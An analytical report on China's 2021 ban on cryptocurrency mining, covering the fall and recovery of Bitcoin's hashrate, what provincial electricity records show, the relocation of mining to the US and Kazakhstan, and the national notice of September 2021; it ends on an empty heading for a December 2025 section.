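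The number of these farms that closed in June is unknown, and the results of the reports due on 25 June don't appear to be public. Caixin's *The Workers Behind Sichuan’s Bitcoin Farm* (2021) says that dozens of mining firms closed that month, which could mean the 26 and a few others, or many more. Global Times estimated that the bans in all the main mining provinces together would shut down over 90 percent of China's mining capacity, though AFP's report attributes that result to the closures in Sichuan. The estimate seems to come from Shentu Qingchun, the head of a blockchain company in Shenzhen, rather than from inspections.

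Some people in the business planned to continue on a smaller scale. Ye Lang told Caixin that the ban applied to companies, not individuals, and hoped to buy old machines and start again. The notice contains no such exception and requires power companies to cut off any mining project they find among their customers. But a few machines in a house would be much harder to spot in electricity records than a farm that drew more than 100 megawatts.

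Ya'an's officials seem to have expected a long search. At their meeting on 17 June, they promised the province that they would root out all Bitcoin and Ether mining in the city within one year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Caixin.

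## How far and how fast Bitcoin's global computing power fell

By the end of June 2021, less than two weeks after Sichuan's order, Bitcoin's global hashrate had fallen to roughly 90 EH/s, about half its mid-May level of roughly 180 EH/s. About a third of the loss came before 9 June, when officials shut down mining in Xinjiang's Zhundong park. The steepest fall came in the ten days after Sichuan's order.

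Published figures for the fall in Bitcoin's hashrate, its global computing power, range from 28 to 52 percent. Comparing the highest and lowest published hashrates gives a fall of 71 percent. All these figures are calculated from the same blocks, but they differ because analysts averaged over periods from one day to almost three weeks and measured the fall from different starting points.

### The fall week by week

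Glassnode's *The Week On-chain (Week 27, 2021)* reports that the hashrate peaked at around 180 EH/s in April and early May, using 24-hour averages. CoinDesk, which also used Glassnode's data, gives a record seven-day average of 180.6 EH/s in mid-May. The news site BitPush reported a higher record from BTC.com, 197.61 EH/s on 13 May. That is probably a one-day estimate. Such estimates have a typical error of 8 percent, so a true hashrate of 180 EH/s can easily produce an estimate of 195.

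By 13 June the seven-day average had fallen to 136.5 EH/s, according to Copeland's *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*. *23-minute blocks* (2021), by the research firm K33, gives 91 EH/s for 27 June, down from 116 EH/s about a week earlier. The lowest one-day figure, also for 27 June, is 57.47 EH/s, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By mid-July the seven-day average was back at 100 EH/s, according to the mining-data site Hashrate Index (2021).

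| Date in 2021 | Hashrate (EH/s) | Averaging period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | about 180 | 24 hours | Glassnode |
| Mid-May | 180.6 | 7 days | CoinDesk |
| 13 June | 136.5 | 7 days | Copeland |
| 15 June | 129.1 | 7 days | CoinDesk |
| 18 June | 127 | 7 days | The Block |
| 19 June | 111 | 1 day | The Block |
| About 20 June | 116 | 7 days | K33 |
| 27 June | 91 | 7 days | K33 |
| 27 June | 57.5 | 1 day | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
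| 28 June | 65 | 24 hours | Glassnode |
| 29 June | 90.6 | 7 days | CoinDesk |
| 3 July | 85 | 7 days | Copeland |
| Early July | 88 to 110 | 24 hours | Glassnode |
| 17 July | 100.1 | 7 days | Hashrate Index |

The seven-day average fell by 25 EH/s, more than a fifth, in the week to 27 June alone. At the end of the month, CoinDesk reported that the average had stabilised after falling for ten straight days. The report was slightly premature, since Copeland's figure for 3 July is lower.

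### The low of 27 June

Reports of the episode give three different lows. Cambridge's figure is 57.47 EH/s, Glassnode's is 65 EH/s, and Forkast's *Bitcoin hashrate falls to lowest in 22 months amid China mining clampdown* gives 58.80 EH/s for 27 June, citing the data site Blockchain.com.

The Cambridge figure is easy to reproduce. Glassnode counted only 58 blocks on the slowest day, against the usual 144. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 58 blocks a day is one every 1,490 seconds, or just under 25 minutes. The difficulty at the time was 19.93 trillion, and the usual formula gives:

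2^32 × 19.93 trillion ÷ 1,490 seconds = about 57.5 EH/s

Forkast's number corresponds to about 59 blocks. A difference of one block may come from inaccurate timestamps, which miners supply for the blocks they find. *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (Bowden, Keeler and colleagues, 2018) explains that the network accepts times up to two hours in the future. Of the 500,000 blocks examined in the paper, 13,618 had an earlier time than the block before. A block found near midnight can therefore count towards the wrong day. Such errors hardly affect an average over hundreds of blocks.

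Glassnode's estimate of 65 EH/s would require about 66 blocks in 24 hours, but Glassnode counted 58. Its average block interval of 1,958 seconds would mean 44 blocks. That interval may be an average of hourly averages, a method that exaggerates slow periods, as it did for the April outage. Glassnode's date of 28 June probably marks the end of the same 24 hours, since K33 and CoinDesk both used its data and put the slow day on Sunday 27 June.

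Chance matters more than any of these differences. A count of 58 blocks has a typical error (one standard deviation) of about 7.6 blocks, the square root of 58, or 13 percent. The true hashrate that day could easily have been between 50 and 65 EH/s. It was probably in the upper part of that range or above it, because analysts picked this day for being the slowest.

Some machines were probably off that Sunday and running again soon afterwards, since bad luck alone is unlikely to explain why miners found so few blocks. At 90 EH/s, roughly the weekly average at the time, they would have found about 91 blocks a day, and a day with 58 or fewer would happen by chance only about once in 20 years. The reasons for the outage are unknown.

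The figure of 57.47 EH/s is therefore right for the worst day but is a poor measure of the lasting loss. Glassnode's range for the following week, 88 to 110 EH/s, is a better guide. Glassnode calculates this as a fall of 38 to 49 percent, although from a peak of exactly 180 EH/s it would be 39 to 51 percent. The seven-day averages show a similar fall, of 53 percent at the bottom on 3 July and 45 percent two weeks later.

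### The difficulty reset of 3 July

Bitcoin's mining difficulty is a check on these estimates because it doesn't depend on any analyst's choice of averaging period. At 6:25 UTC on 3 July it fell 27.9 percent, from 19.93 trillion to 14.36 trillion, which was the largest drop in Bitcoin's history according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Records Largest Drop in History, Price Jumps*.

The average block time between 13 June and 3 July was 13.9 minutes, which is ten minutes divided by the ratio of the new difficulty to the old. Copeland reports the same figure. At the old difficulty, this block time corresponds to average computing power of about 103 EH/s, with a typical error of about 2 percent for a sample of 2,016 blocks. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Miners Earned 23K BTC in June, Down 27% From New Year* (2021) notes that the period lasted 19 days instead of 14.

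CoinDesk gives the mean hashrate for the same period as 87.7 EH/s, which can't be right. At that rate, blocks would have taken more than 16 minutes each and the reset would have come about three days later than it did. The figure is probably an average over a shorter time at the end of the period.

Each difficulty reset can be used to estimate the average computing power over the previous 2,016 blocks. Because the new difficulty aims for ten-minute blocks, each trillion of difficulty corresponds to an average of about 7.16 EH/s. The table applies this conversion to five resets. The peak difficulty comes from *Graphing China's Cryptocurrency Crackdown* (DSHR's Blog, 2021), the next value from ForkLog, and the last, an estimate made on the day of the reset, from Hashrate Index.

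| Period | Difficulty set at its end (trillions) | Average hashrate (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Early May to 13 May | 25.05 | 179 |
| 13 to 29 May | 21.05 | 151 |
| 29 May to 13 June | 19.93 | 143 |
| 13 June to 3 July | 14.36 | 103 |
| 3 to 17 July | about 13.7 | 98 |

These averages confirm the May peak of about 180 EH/s and agree with BTC.com's own average of 142.68 EH/s for the third period, which Forkast (2021) reported.

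The reset of 3 July understates the loss because it compares the second half of June with the first half, when the hashrate was already a fifth below its peak. The later period also includes several days when most of Sichuan's farms were still running, so its average of 103 EH/s is higher than the level at the end of the period. The hashrate fell 45 percent from its peak in early May to its average for 3 to 17 July, which is within Glassnode's range.

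### Why pool figures moved first

Large Chinese mining pools lost 10 to 30 percent of their computing power within a day of the June orders, while estimates for the whole network changed much less. These estimates lagged mainly because of how analysts calculate them.

If farms with 20 EH/s shut down at 2 p.m. Chinese time (6:00 UTC) on a network of 150 EH/s, they are off for three-quarters of the UTC day. That day's average falls by 15 EH/s, or 10 percent, which is hard to distinguish from random variation in a one-day estimate. The seven-day average falls by only about 2 EH/s on the first day and takes another week to reflect the full loss.

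Jameson Lopp showed in *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?* that estimates from short periods can be far off. At a time in 2023 when the true hashrate was around 350 EH/s, the latest block alone gave an estimate of 4,470 EH/s. The latest five blocks gave 375 and the latest 1,000 gave 342. The latest 10,000 blocks, which covered about ten weeks, gave 322 because the network had been smaller at the start of that period. Lopp distrusts any estimate that covers less than a week, and Blockchain.com also recommends a seven-day average in the notes to its chart *Total Hash Rate (TH/s)*.

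Luck affects a pool's own figures less because its members send in shares, which are guesses that meet a much easier target than a block requires. Machines find shares far more often than blocks, so the pool can tell within hours that its members have lost power. Outsiders can't verify the pools' published figures, but when Lopp added them up, the total of 362 EH/s was close to the estimate from 1,000 blocks.

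The drop later appeared in the network figures. On 11 June, two days after the Zhundong order, ForkLog quoted estimates of 123.5 EH/s from Coin Metrics and 120.6 EH/s from BitInfoCharts. It doesn't give the averaging period, but these were probably one-day figures, since the seven-day average was still above 136 EH/s on 13 June.

A single slow block, such as the one that took 68 minutes on the night of Sichuan's deadline, is a poor measure of how far computing power fell. Copeland mentions a block that took 129 minutes on 1 July, the longest wait since 2011, but when blocks average about 16 minutes, a wait that long happens by chance roughly once a month.

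### How much of the fall the orders caused

The evidence for why machines stopped comes from when and where computing power fell, since the cause can't be determined from missing blocks alone.

The network lost 28 EH/s between early May and the second half of that month, too early for the June orders to be the cause. Inner Mongolia's deadline had just passed, and Sichuan's grid company had begun limiting power in Aba on 16 May. Trucks were taking machines south for the wet season. Bitcoin's price also fell sharply in May, and after the 21 May directive some owners stopped buying machines or looked for sites abroad. No available data show how much each of these contributed to the loss.

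The main alternative explanation for the June fall is the drop in Bitcoin's price. According to an analysis by the mining company Compass Mining, cited by Forkast, hashrate generally follows Bitcoin's price, which had dropped by almost half from its April record of $64,829.

Most of the fall in Bitcoin's price came before June, too early to match the fall in the hashrate. The price ended June only 6 percent lower than it began, according to figures from the data company CryptoCompare quoted on DSHR's Blog, while the hashrate fell by more than a third.

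Mining was also still profitable. According to Hashrate Index's *The Hashrace Begins* (2021), a machine earned 23 cents a day for each trillion guesses per second just before the July reset. At that rate, a machine that used 50 joules per trillion guesses would have broken even at an electricity price of about $190 per megawatt-hour, several times what Chinese farms paid. One that used twice as much electricity would still have broken even at $95.

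After the reset, earnings jumped to 33 cents. Owners who had switched off their machines because of the price would have had good reason to restart them that weekend. But the seven-day average of computing power rose slowly to about 100 EH/s and stayed there for three weeks, according to The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas*.

Seasonal migration can explain some of the fall in May and early June, but not a loss that lasted into August. Machines that leave Xinjiang in May normally restart when they reach Sichuan. In 2021 many of them must have reached farms that closed on or around 20 June, so the order prolonged what would normally have been a short interruption.

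Some owners probably stopped before anyone cut their power. The pool 1THash, owned by a Sichuan company, lost about 70 percent of its computing power in the week before 15 June, according to Compass Mining figures reported by CoinDesk. Sichuan had not yet issued its order. The company may have been moving machines early, or its members may have had farms in Xinjiang. Early departures are an effect of the crackdown, but they don't show that power cuts work quickly.

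Sam Doctor, a strategist at the financial firm BitOoda, told CoinDesk that a little of the fall came from Iran. Rauchs put Iran's share of world mining at 4.6 percent in April, so Iran could have accounted for at most about 8 EH/s of the fall.

The location of the fall is strong evidence that its cause was in China. Foreign pools held steady on 9 June, and, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, US mining grew from 15.74 EH/s in January to 26.18 EH/s in June. American and Chinese farms sold bitcoins at the same price, so if the price had caused the fall, mining should have shrunk in the US too.

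*The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) cites Cambridge data that put Chinese mining at 70.9 exahashes per second (EH/s) in May, or 44 percent of the world total, and at zero in July. The May figures imply a global total of about 161 EH/s. Based on the difficulty reset, the total was 98 EH/s in the first half of July. The total therefore fell by 63 EH/s, while recorded Chinese mining fell by 71 EH/s and recorded mining elsewhere grew slightly.

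The Cambridge figures probably overstate China's loss. The centre itself thinks that many Chinese miners carried on in secret behind foreign proxy servers.

Rauchs (2021) notes in *Geographic shift* that the global hashrate fell 38 percent in June, roughly China's share before the crackdown, and infers that Chinese miners "ceased operations simultaneously". The size of the fall supports the link to China, but the weekly figures don't support "simultaneously", because the hashrate fell over most of the month, with a large drop after each of the two main orders.

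Fortune (2021) also overstates the speed. It reports industry analysts' estimate that more than 70 percent of China's mining capacity went offline in one week of June. If they meant capacity before the crackdown, the loss would be about 50 EH/s, more than the whole network lost between 18 June and the end of the month. The estimate is more plausible as a share of the Chinese farms still running in mid-June.

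The hashrate fell from about 150 EH/s just before the Zhundong order to about 90 EH/s at the end of the month. This 60 EH/s drop was two-thirds of the total fall from the May peak, and the orders, along with owners leaving ahead of them, probably caused most of it. The crackdown also caused some of the earlier third of the fall, through Inner Mongolia's closures and the reaction to the directive, but how much is unknown.

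### Bitcoin compared with Ethereum

Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, used the crackdown as a natural experiment to test whether a network recovers more easily from a shock when its miners use flexible equipment. China's crackdown applied to both Bitcoin and Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners need specialized chips called ASICs, while Ethereum miners then mainly used graphics cards, which owners can resell or use for other computing.

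The team counted the blocks that each Bitcoin and Ethereum miner or pool produced every day from July 2020 to March 2022. They then measured how the difference between the two networks changed after 15 May 2021, a method called difference-in-differences. Ethereum served as the comparison for what might have happened to Bitcoin if its mining hardware had been more flexible.

Their main measure of decentralisation is Shannon entropy:

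entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is one producer's share of the day's blocks, and the sum runs over all producers. The entropy is higher when more producers have similar shares. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal-sized producers that would have the same entropy.

Bitcoin's entropy was 3.688 bits before the ban and fell by 0.209 bits relative to Ethereum's, equivalent to going from about 13 equal producers to 11. The effect lasted more than six months, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of moving or reusing ASICs.

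Two further analyses weaken this result. When the team split the period, they found no significant change in entropy between 15 May and the end of July, while the farms were closing, and the fall came afterwards. In one robustness check, controlling for other characteristics of the two networks reduced the effect to 0.109 bits, which was not statistically significant.

Entropy also doesn't measure lost computing power. Most of Bitcoin's large block producers are pools, and if every pool lost half its members, the entropy would stay the same. The producers that disappeared after the ban had held only about 0.015 percent of the network's computing power, so nearly all the missing machines had belonged to pools or miners that stayed in business.

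The study's hashrate figures are more useful for identifying the cause. From peak to trough, Bitcoin's hashrate fell by 51.1 percent and Ethereum's by 25.8 percent. China's larger share of Bitcoin mining readily explains the difference. Ju and colleagues put that share at about 75 percent, against 25 percent for Ethereum, but the Bitcoin figure was out of date by 2021. A common fall in price doesn't readily explain the difference, because the two currencies' prices moved closely together, with a correlation of 0.93.

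They also date the ban to 15 May, six days before the committee met. They chose that date because the hashrate peaked then, so their 51.1 percent drop includes losses from before the directive.

An appendix has a second dating problem, with China's monthly shares of Bitcoin mining evidently listed one month early. It gives 43.98 percent for April 2021, 34.25 percent for May, zero for June and July, and 22.29 percent for August. The Cambridge centre, which produced the data, gives 46 percent for April, zero for July and August, and 22.29 percent for September. DSHR's Blog lists the 44 percent figure under May.

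On the corrected dates, China still had about a third of global mining on average in June, the month of the orders. Its computing power averaged about 41 EH/s that month, down from 70.9 EH/s in May. Recorded mining in China reached zero only in July, which is consistent with farms closing in stages during June.

### The recovery by early 2022

*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that the hashrate should eventually recover after a ban, unless the ban permanently lowers Bitcoin's price. Once the difficulty has adjusted, Bitcoin pays out about the same total reward however many machines are running. If a ban removes some of them, the rest earn more, and the higher income attracts new mining elsewhere. The paper adds that recovery could take time if manufacturers have not yet made the machines to replace those lost.

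In 2021, owners of existing mining machines needed somewhere to plug them in. Hashrate Index found that newer models lost about 32 percent of their resale value in June, as equipment from China came onto the second-hand market.

The hashrate stayed near 100 EH/s for most of July. In August the 30-day average reached 120 EH/s, according to Coin Metrics data in Bitcoin Magazine. By mid-October the hashrate was still about 15 percent below its peak, DSHR's Blog reported. It reached 193.64 EH/s on 21 December and a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

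The December and February figures are probably one-day estimates, like the centre's low for June, so they aren't comparable with the seven-day peak of 180.6 EH/s. The centre may call 193.64 EH/s an almost full recovery because it is comparing that figure with BTC.com's highest for May, 197.61 EH/s. The centre's data for January 2022 imply a monthly average of about 188 EH/s, which would put the network above its seven-day May peak about seven months after the crackdown began.

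## What electricity data show, and how long the shutdown lasted

If the missing machines had lost power in China, the provinces that hosted them should have used less electricity afterwards. George and colleagues tested this with monthly records for 31 Chinese provinces from January 2018 to July 2023. They estimate that electricity use in the four main mining provinces fell by 4,679 gigawatt-hours (GWh) per month after the ban. That is an average load of about 6.4 gigawatts, almost twice what China's Bitcoin machines probably drew in May 2021.

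The shutdown was also brief. Recorded mining in China stayed at zero for two months, and by January 2022 it had recovered to more than half its level before the June orders.

### Mining provinces compared with the rest

George and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method that Ju and colleagues applied to Bitcoin and Ethereum. For example, if monthly electricity use rose by 2,000 GWh in a typical province without much mining but by only 830 GWh in a typical mining province, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1,170 GWh, even though use rose in both.

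The mining provinces in the study are Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and Yunnan. The comparison group includes Qinghai, which had too few mining farms to matter. The team treated May 2021 onward as the period after the ban. They adjusted for weather and for each province's seasonal pattern and long-run trend, and removed any change that all provinces shared in a given month.

One paper found that electricity use fell by 1,170 GWh a month in each mining province, or 5 percent of the average before the ban. It put the combined drop in the four provinces at 0.59 percent of national consumption. China used about 693,000 GWh a month in 2021, so the drop was closer to 0.7 percent of that year's consumption.

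The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from a fall of about 2,480 GWh per province to a rise of about 140 GWh. A second method gives more weight to comparison provinces whose consumption had earlier risen and fallen like that of the mining provinces. The estimated fall under this method was 1,039 GWh, with a range from almost zero to about 2,070 GWh.

The results for individual provinces are harder to accept. The table sets them beside separate figures for mining, converted to the same unit.

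| | Estimated change (GWh a month) | As an average load (GW) | Separate figure for mining (GWh a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | −2,867 | −3.9 | 548 (official saving from 45 farms) |
| Yunnan | −1,738 | −2.4 | 167 (official saving from 246 hydropower stations) |
| Xinjiang | −444 | −0.6 | up to 1,390 (The Block's 1.9 GW of closed capacity) |
| Sichuan | +354, not significant | +0.5 | 95 to 125 (the Heishui farm alone, at its peak) |

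Xinjiang had about a quarter of the world's Bitcoin mining that spring, but its estimated fall is the smallest of the three. Yunnan's is four times as large, although Yunnan had less than a tenth of Chinese mining in April. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Xinjiang's machines, all of Yunnan's Bitcoin mining would have used about 225 GWh a month, an eighth of Yunnan's estimated fall.

Something other than mining probably reduced electricity use in both Inner Mongolia and Yunnan. Yunnan's official savings figure covers only illegally supplied farms, and Science and Technology Daily's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* (2022) describes Inner Mongolia's as theoretical. But to close the gap, officials would have had to miss four-fifths of the mining in Inner Mongolia and nine-tenths in Yunnan, which is unlikely when mining used so much electricity.

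### Smelters, energy targets and the autumn rationing

The March 2021 notice that banned cryptocurrency mining in Inner Mongolia also stopped approvals for new steel, cement and aluminium capacity and capped the region's growth in energy use. Comparing electricity use between provinces therefore can't separate the effect of the mining ban from the effect of the limits on other industries.

Inner Mongolia's February draft gave existing farms until the end of April to close, but George and colleagues write that it left those farms alone. Their main analysis therefore counts March and April 2021 as normal months there, although some farms were already moving out. In another version, they start the ban after February in Inner Mongolia, in May in Xinjiang, and in June in Sichuan and Yunnan. The estimated fall grew slightly, to 1,245 GWh per province, but was no longer statistically significant.

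In Yunnan, the most likely explanation is aluminium smelting, which had grown quickly until the province began rationing electricity. The statistical model projects each province's earlier trend forward, so if power shortages stopped the smelters from growing, its estimate of the mining ban's effect would include some of the lost growth.

Rationing became much more widespread in September and October 2021, when officials in much of China restricted power to factories because coal was scarce and many provinces were in danger of missing their energy targets. The method removes changes common to all provinces, but these cuts varied a great deal between provinces and so could distort the comparison.

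George and colleagues have no direct measure of rationing. Their closest substitute is a variable that applies from June 2021 onwards to the nine provinces that received the NDRC's most serious energy warning. Adding it raised the estimated fall to 1,247 GWh. They also controlled for the strictness of COVID-19 restrictions and for night-time light, a rough guide to economic activity. With all three controls, the estimate was 1,190 GWh, almost the same as the original.

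That is somewhat reassuring, but a warning in June is a poor guide to which provinces lost power in October. The list included Xinjiang and Yunnan but not Inner Mongolia, which had the largest estimated fall. Night lights also can't show that a smelter is running at half capacity if its lamps are still on. Power cuts in Yunnan or Inner Mongolia would make the ban's effect look larger than it was, while cuts to factories in Guangdong or Jiangsu, which are in the comparison group, would make it look smaller.

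### The month-by-month results

In a separate analysis, George and colleagues estimated the difference between mining and other provinces for each month from a year before the ban to a year after it. They did this mainly to check whether the two groups were already moving apart before the ban, and found no sign of it, which supports the comparison. They charted the monthly estimates but did not discuss the summer months individually, and their headline figure is an average over the 27 months from May 2021 to July 2023.

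The monthly estimates use April 2021 as their baseline, but that month was unusual because Xinjiang's mining farms were without power for about a week and Inner Mongolia's were under orders to leave. A loss of 2,000 megawatts for seven days is 336 GWh, or an average of 84 GWh for each of the four provinces. The estimates therefore slightly understate the fall, but not by enough to change the overall result.

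Monthly figures are also too coarse to show exactly when a farm shut down. A farm that stopped on 9 June and one that stopped on 20 June would both show up as lower consumption in June. Estimates of how quickly the farms closed have to rely on the orders and the hashrate.

### Why 6.4 gigawatts is probably too high

The hashrate gives a separate estimate of the electricity that mining used. At 20 trillion guesses per second for each kilowatt, China's hashrate of 70.9 EH/s in May 2021 required about 3.5 gigawatts. That is 2.9 gigawatts less than the fall in the provincial records.

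Some of the difference is easy to explain. If every machine had been as inefficient as Bitmain's older S15, the load would have been 4.1 gigawatts, and fans and other equipment might have added a tenth. The ban also covered other cryptocurrencies. George and colleagues compare Ethereum's total consumption with that of Ghana or Paraguay, and Ju and colleagues estimate that a quarter of Ethereum mining took place in China. Combining the two would add about half a gigawatt. These generous assumptions bring the total to around 5 gigawatts.

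Two other considerations widen the gap. Closing farms that ran on off-grid hydropower may not have reduced the recorded total at all, and many Chinese farms were running again by the autumn. An average over more than two years should therefore be lower than the May 2021 load, unless mining in China would otherwise have grown strongly.

Sampling error could account for the whole difference. The 95 percent range for the four provinces together runs from a rise of 0.8 gigawatts to a fall of 13.6, so 3.5 gigawatts is well inside it. The electricity records are useful evidence that consumption fell in the mining provinces relative to the rest of China, but the hashrate gives a better estimate of the size of the load.

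### Where the spare electricity went

The four provinces already sent more than a third of the electricity they generated to the rest of China. After the ban, each exported an average of 1,679 GWh more per month, an increase of 14 percent.

The ban can't have caused the whole rise in exports, because exports rose by more than consumption fell. Most of the increase came from Sichuan and Yunnan, where the very large Wudongde and Baihetan dams added capacity. George and colleagues date both to June 2021, the month of the shutdowns, and attribute much of the extra power to them.

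Inner Mongolia's data are easier to interpret because the region had no new dams. Its estimated consumption fell by 2,867 GWh a month, while its generation fell by 1,414 GWh and its exports rose by 1,358 GWh. About half of the electricity that the region no longer used went to other provinces, and power stations stopped producing the rest.

Most of the drop in generation came from coal- and gas-fired power stations. Their output fell by 953 GWh a month in each mining province, or 5.5 percent, and the team found no comparable fall in wind, solar or hydropower. Even in Yunnan, which gets over 80 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, fossil generation fell by 903 GWh. A mine that runs on hydropower can still cause more coal to be burned elsewhere if it takes electricity that another customer would have used. However, this finding has the same problems as the consumption estimates,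 since rationing electricity to smelters would also have reduced coal use.

### The machines go abroad

The United States' share of global Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8 percent in April 2021 to 35.4 percent by the end of August, according to Rauchs. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 6.8 to about 11 percent.

These percentages exaggerate the growth. The whole network was about a quarter smaller in August than in May, so a country whose mining had not changed would have seen its share rise by a third. That accounts for about half of Russia's gain, but the American and Kazakh increases were much too large to explain this way. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that US mining rose from 26.18 EH/s in June to 42.74 EH/s in August and 70.97 EH/s in January 2022.

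Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity. Its mining peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October, before power cuts and an internet shutdown interrupted it. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered farms.

Customs records track the equipment more directly. George and colleagues compared China's exports of mining machines and their circuit boards with its exports of similar computer products. They did this for the periods before and after the ban, and for countries with and without much mining. Exports of mining equipment to the US rose by $33.8 million a month relative to the comparison. The average rise for Kazakhstan, Russia, Canada, Malaysia and Iran was $11.1 million each, a statistically weaker result. The customs codes are inexact, since the one for circuit boards covers computer parts in general.

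Much of this equipment was probably new. US imports of mining machines rose by $209 million a month, and only $39 million of that increase came directly from China, although some Chinese machines may have travelled through third countries. Imports peaked several months after the ban, whereas owners of closed farms would have wanted to ship their machines at once. George and colleagues conclude that American demand for mining equipment drove the trade more than the disposal of idle Chinese machines did. Machines outside China earned more after the shutdown, which helps to explain that demand.

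### How much of the saving other countries cancelled

Monthly electricity use rose by 416 GWh in each of the five main US mining states, or about 2,080 GWh in total. Offices, shops and industry accounted for the increase, and household use did not rise. Old coal-fired plants in these states generated about 10 percent more electricity, while similar plants elsewhere in the US ran less.

George and colleagues then combined Chinese provinces and US states in one analysis, and concluded that relocation cancelled 31 percent of the ban's effect on electricity use and 37 percent of its effect on fossil generation. They calculated the first figure like this:

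(419 GWh × 5 US states) ÷ (1,692 GWh × 4 Chinese provinces) = 31%

The Chinese number in this formula appears to be wrong. In the paper's statistical model, 1,692 GWh is the difference between the effect in a Chinese mining province and the effect in a US mining state. Electricity use in the US states rose by 419 GWh, so the fall in each Chinese province was 1,692 minus 419, or 1,273 GWh. This is close to the 1,170 GWh from the main analysis, as it should be. With the corrected number, relocation cancelled about 41 percent of the electricity saving. The same correction raises the figure for fossil generation from 37 to about 54 percent.

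The estimate of the American increase may be too high, however, because more than a third of it comes from California. The team found no press reports of large mining farms there and suspected that some of the state's recorded mining was really elsewhere. Without California, the other four states offset only about a quarter of the Chinese saving. The calculation leaves out Kazakhstan and every other destination, so the worldwide offset was larger than the American one.

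### The national notice of September 2021

While miners were moving their machines, Beijing replaced the single clause of 21 May with detailed rules. The NDRC and ten other central bodies, including the People's Bank of China, dated their notice 3 September 2021 and published it on 24 September. The main reasons in the notice for ending mining are energy use and carbon emissions, but it also mentions financial risk.

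Several of its provisions concern electricity:

- Power companies must check new applications for electricity and refuse to connect mining projects.
- Generators may not supply mines. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) notes that the rule singles out small hydropower companies, and Science and Technology Daily adds that it covers direct supply over a private line.
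- Existing mines must pay a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour until they close, and provinces may charge more.

The rule on generators filled the largest gap in the provincial orders because it also covered small private power stations. After September, any power station in China that sold electricity to a mine broke a national rule, whatever its contract or permits.

The surcharge was a weaker measure. At 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it added about $46 per megawatt-hour, while a machine that used 50 joules per trillion guesses would break even at an electricity price of about $275 per megawatt-hour after the July difficulty reset. Several provinces set higher rates: 0.80 yuan (about $124 per megawatt-hour) in Hainan, 1 yuan in Inner Mongolia and 2 yuan in Sichuan. Only Sichuan's surcharge, at about $310, would by itself have made such a machine unprofitable.

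The notice was less abrupt than the June orders. It banned new projects immediately but required provinces to set a timetable for phasing out existing ones. By September most large farms had already closed, so the slower schedule mattered mainly in provinces that had not yet acted.

It also gave local officials a reason to keep looking for mines. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the central government would include the ban on new mining projects in its assessments of how well local governments saved energy. The NDRC also put mining on its national list of industries to eliminate, having dropped it from the list in 2019. Electricity departments were to watch for abnormal consumption, telecom regulators for mining traffic, and banks for unusual flows of money.

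### Mining in public institutions

On 16 November, NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei announced that the crackdown would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned bodies that mined, according to *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021). The commission was also considering punitive electricity prices.

Some of this mining was unintentional. On 12 November Peking University (2021) told its departments that higher authorities had detected mining on some of its computers. The university had investigated and found that malicious software was responsible in most cases. It gave departments five days to check their machines.

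The amounts of electricity were small by then. In October, Jiangsu's telecom regulator reported that 4,502 internet addresses in the province were involved in mining, using 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is a load of about 11 megawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts per address, roughly what one or two mining machines draw. The Heishui farm in Sichuan had used more than ten times as much as all these addresses combined.

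Monitoring continued the following year. In June 2022 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission and the city's development and reform commission told every company running data centres there to inspect its sites and sign a pledge not to mine. A company that broke the pledge would pay higher electricity prices and receive a mark against its public credit record.

### China's share after the ban

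After two months at zero, Chinese mining in the Cambridge data jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September 2021, or 22.29 percent of the world total, second only to the US. By January 2022 China's share had slipped to 21.11 percent, but the network had grown, so Chinese mining had risen to about 40 EH/s, or 56 percent of its May 2021 level.

The Cambridge centre doubted that mining had returned so suddenly, because finding or building enough hidden sites for 30 EH/s would take longer than a month. The researchers thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, had appeared under other countries during the summer, and had later become less cautious. Ireland and Germany together had 9 percent of recorded mining in August, about 11 EH/s, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country.

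The network's total hash rate limits how much mining could have continued secretly in China. About 90 EH/s was outside China in May, and the whole world had 98 EH/s in the first half of July. If foreign mining had not shrunk, at most 8 EH/s was still running in China, or about 16 EH/s if all of Iran's mining had stopped. Unless the Cambridge figure for China in May was much too low, a large part of the 30 EH/s recorded there in September must have restarted between July and September. The June shutdown was therefore nearly complete for a few weeks and began to reverse that summer.

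Science and Technology Daily wrote in January 2022 that large farms had essentially disappeared by the end of 2021. The Cambridge figure for the same month fits this claim only if most of the remaining machines were at smaller sites.

Four years after the crackdown, China was still one of the largest mining countries. In November 2025 Reuters reported a "quiet resurgence" and put China's share at 14 percent, according to ForkLog. That share was smaller than in January 2022, but the network had grown much larger. Fourteen percent of a global hashrate of about 1,125 EH/s is nearly 160 EH/s, more than twice China's level before the ban. The electricity load grew much less than the hashrate because newer machines use far less electricity for each guess. Even if all the machines in China were recent models, they would still have drawn about 2 gigawatts.

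### The Xinjiang shutdown of December 2025

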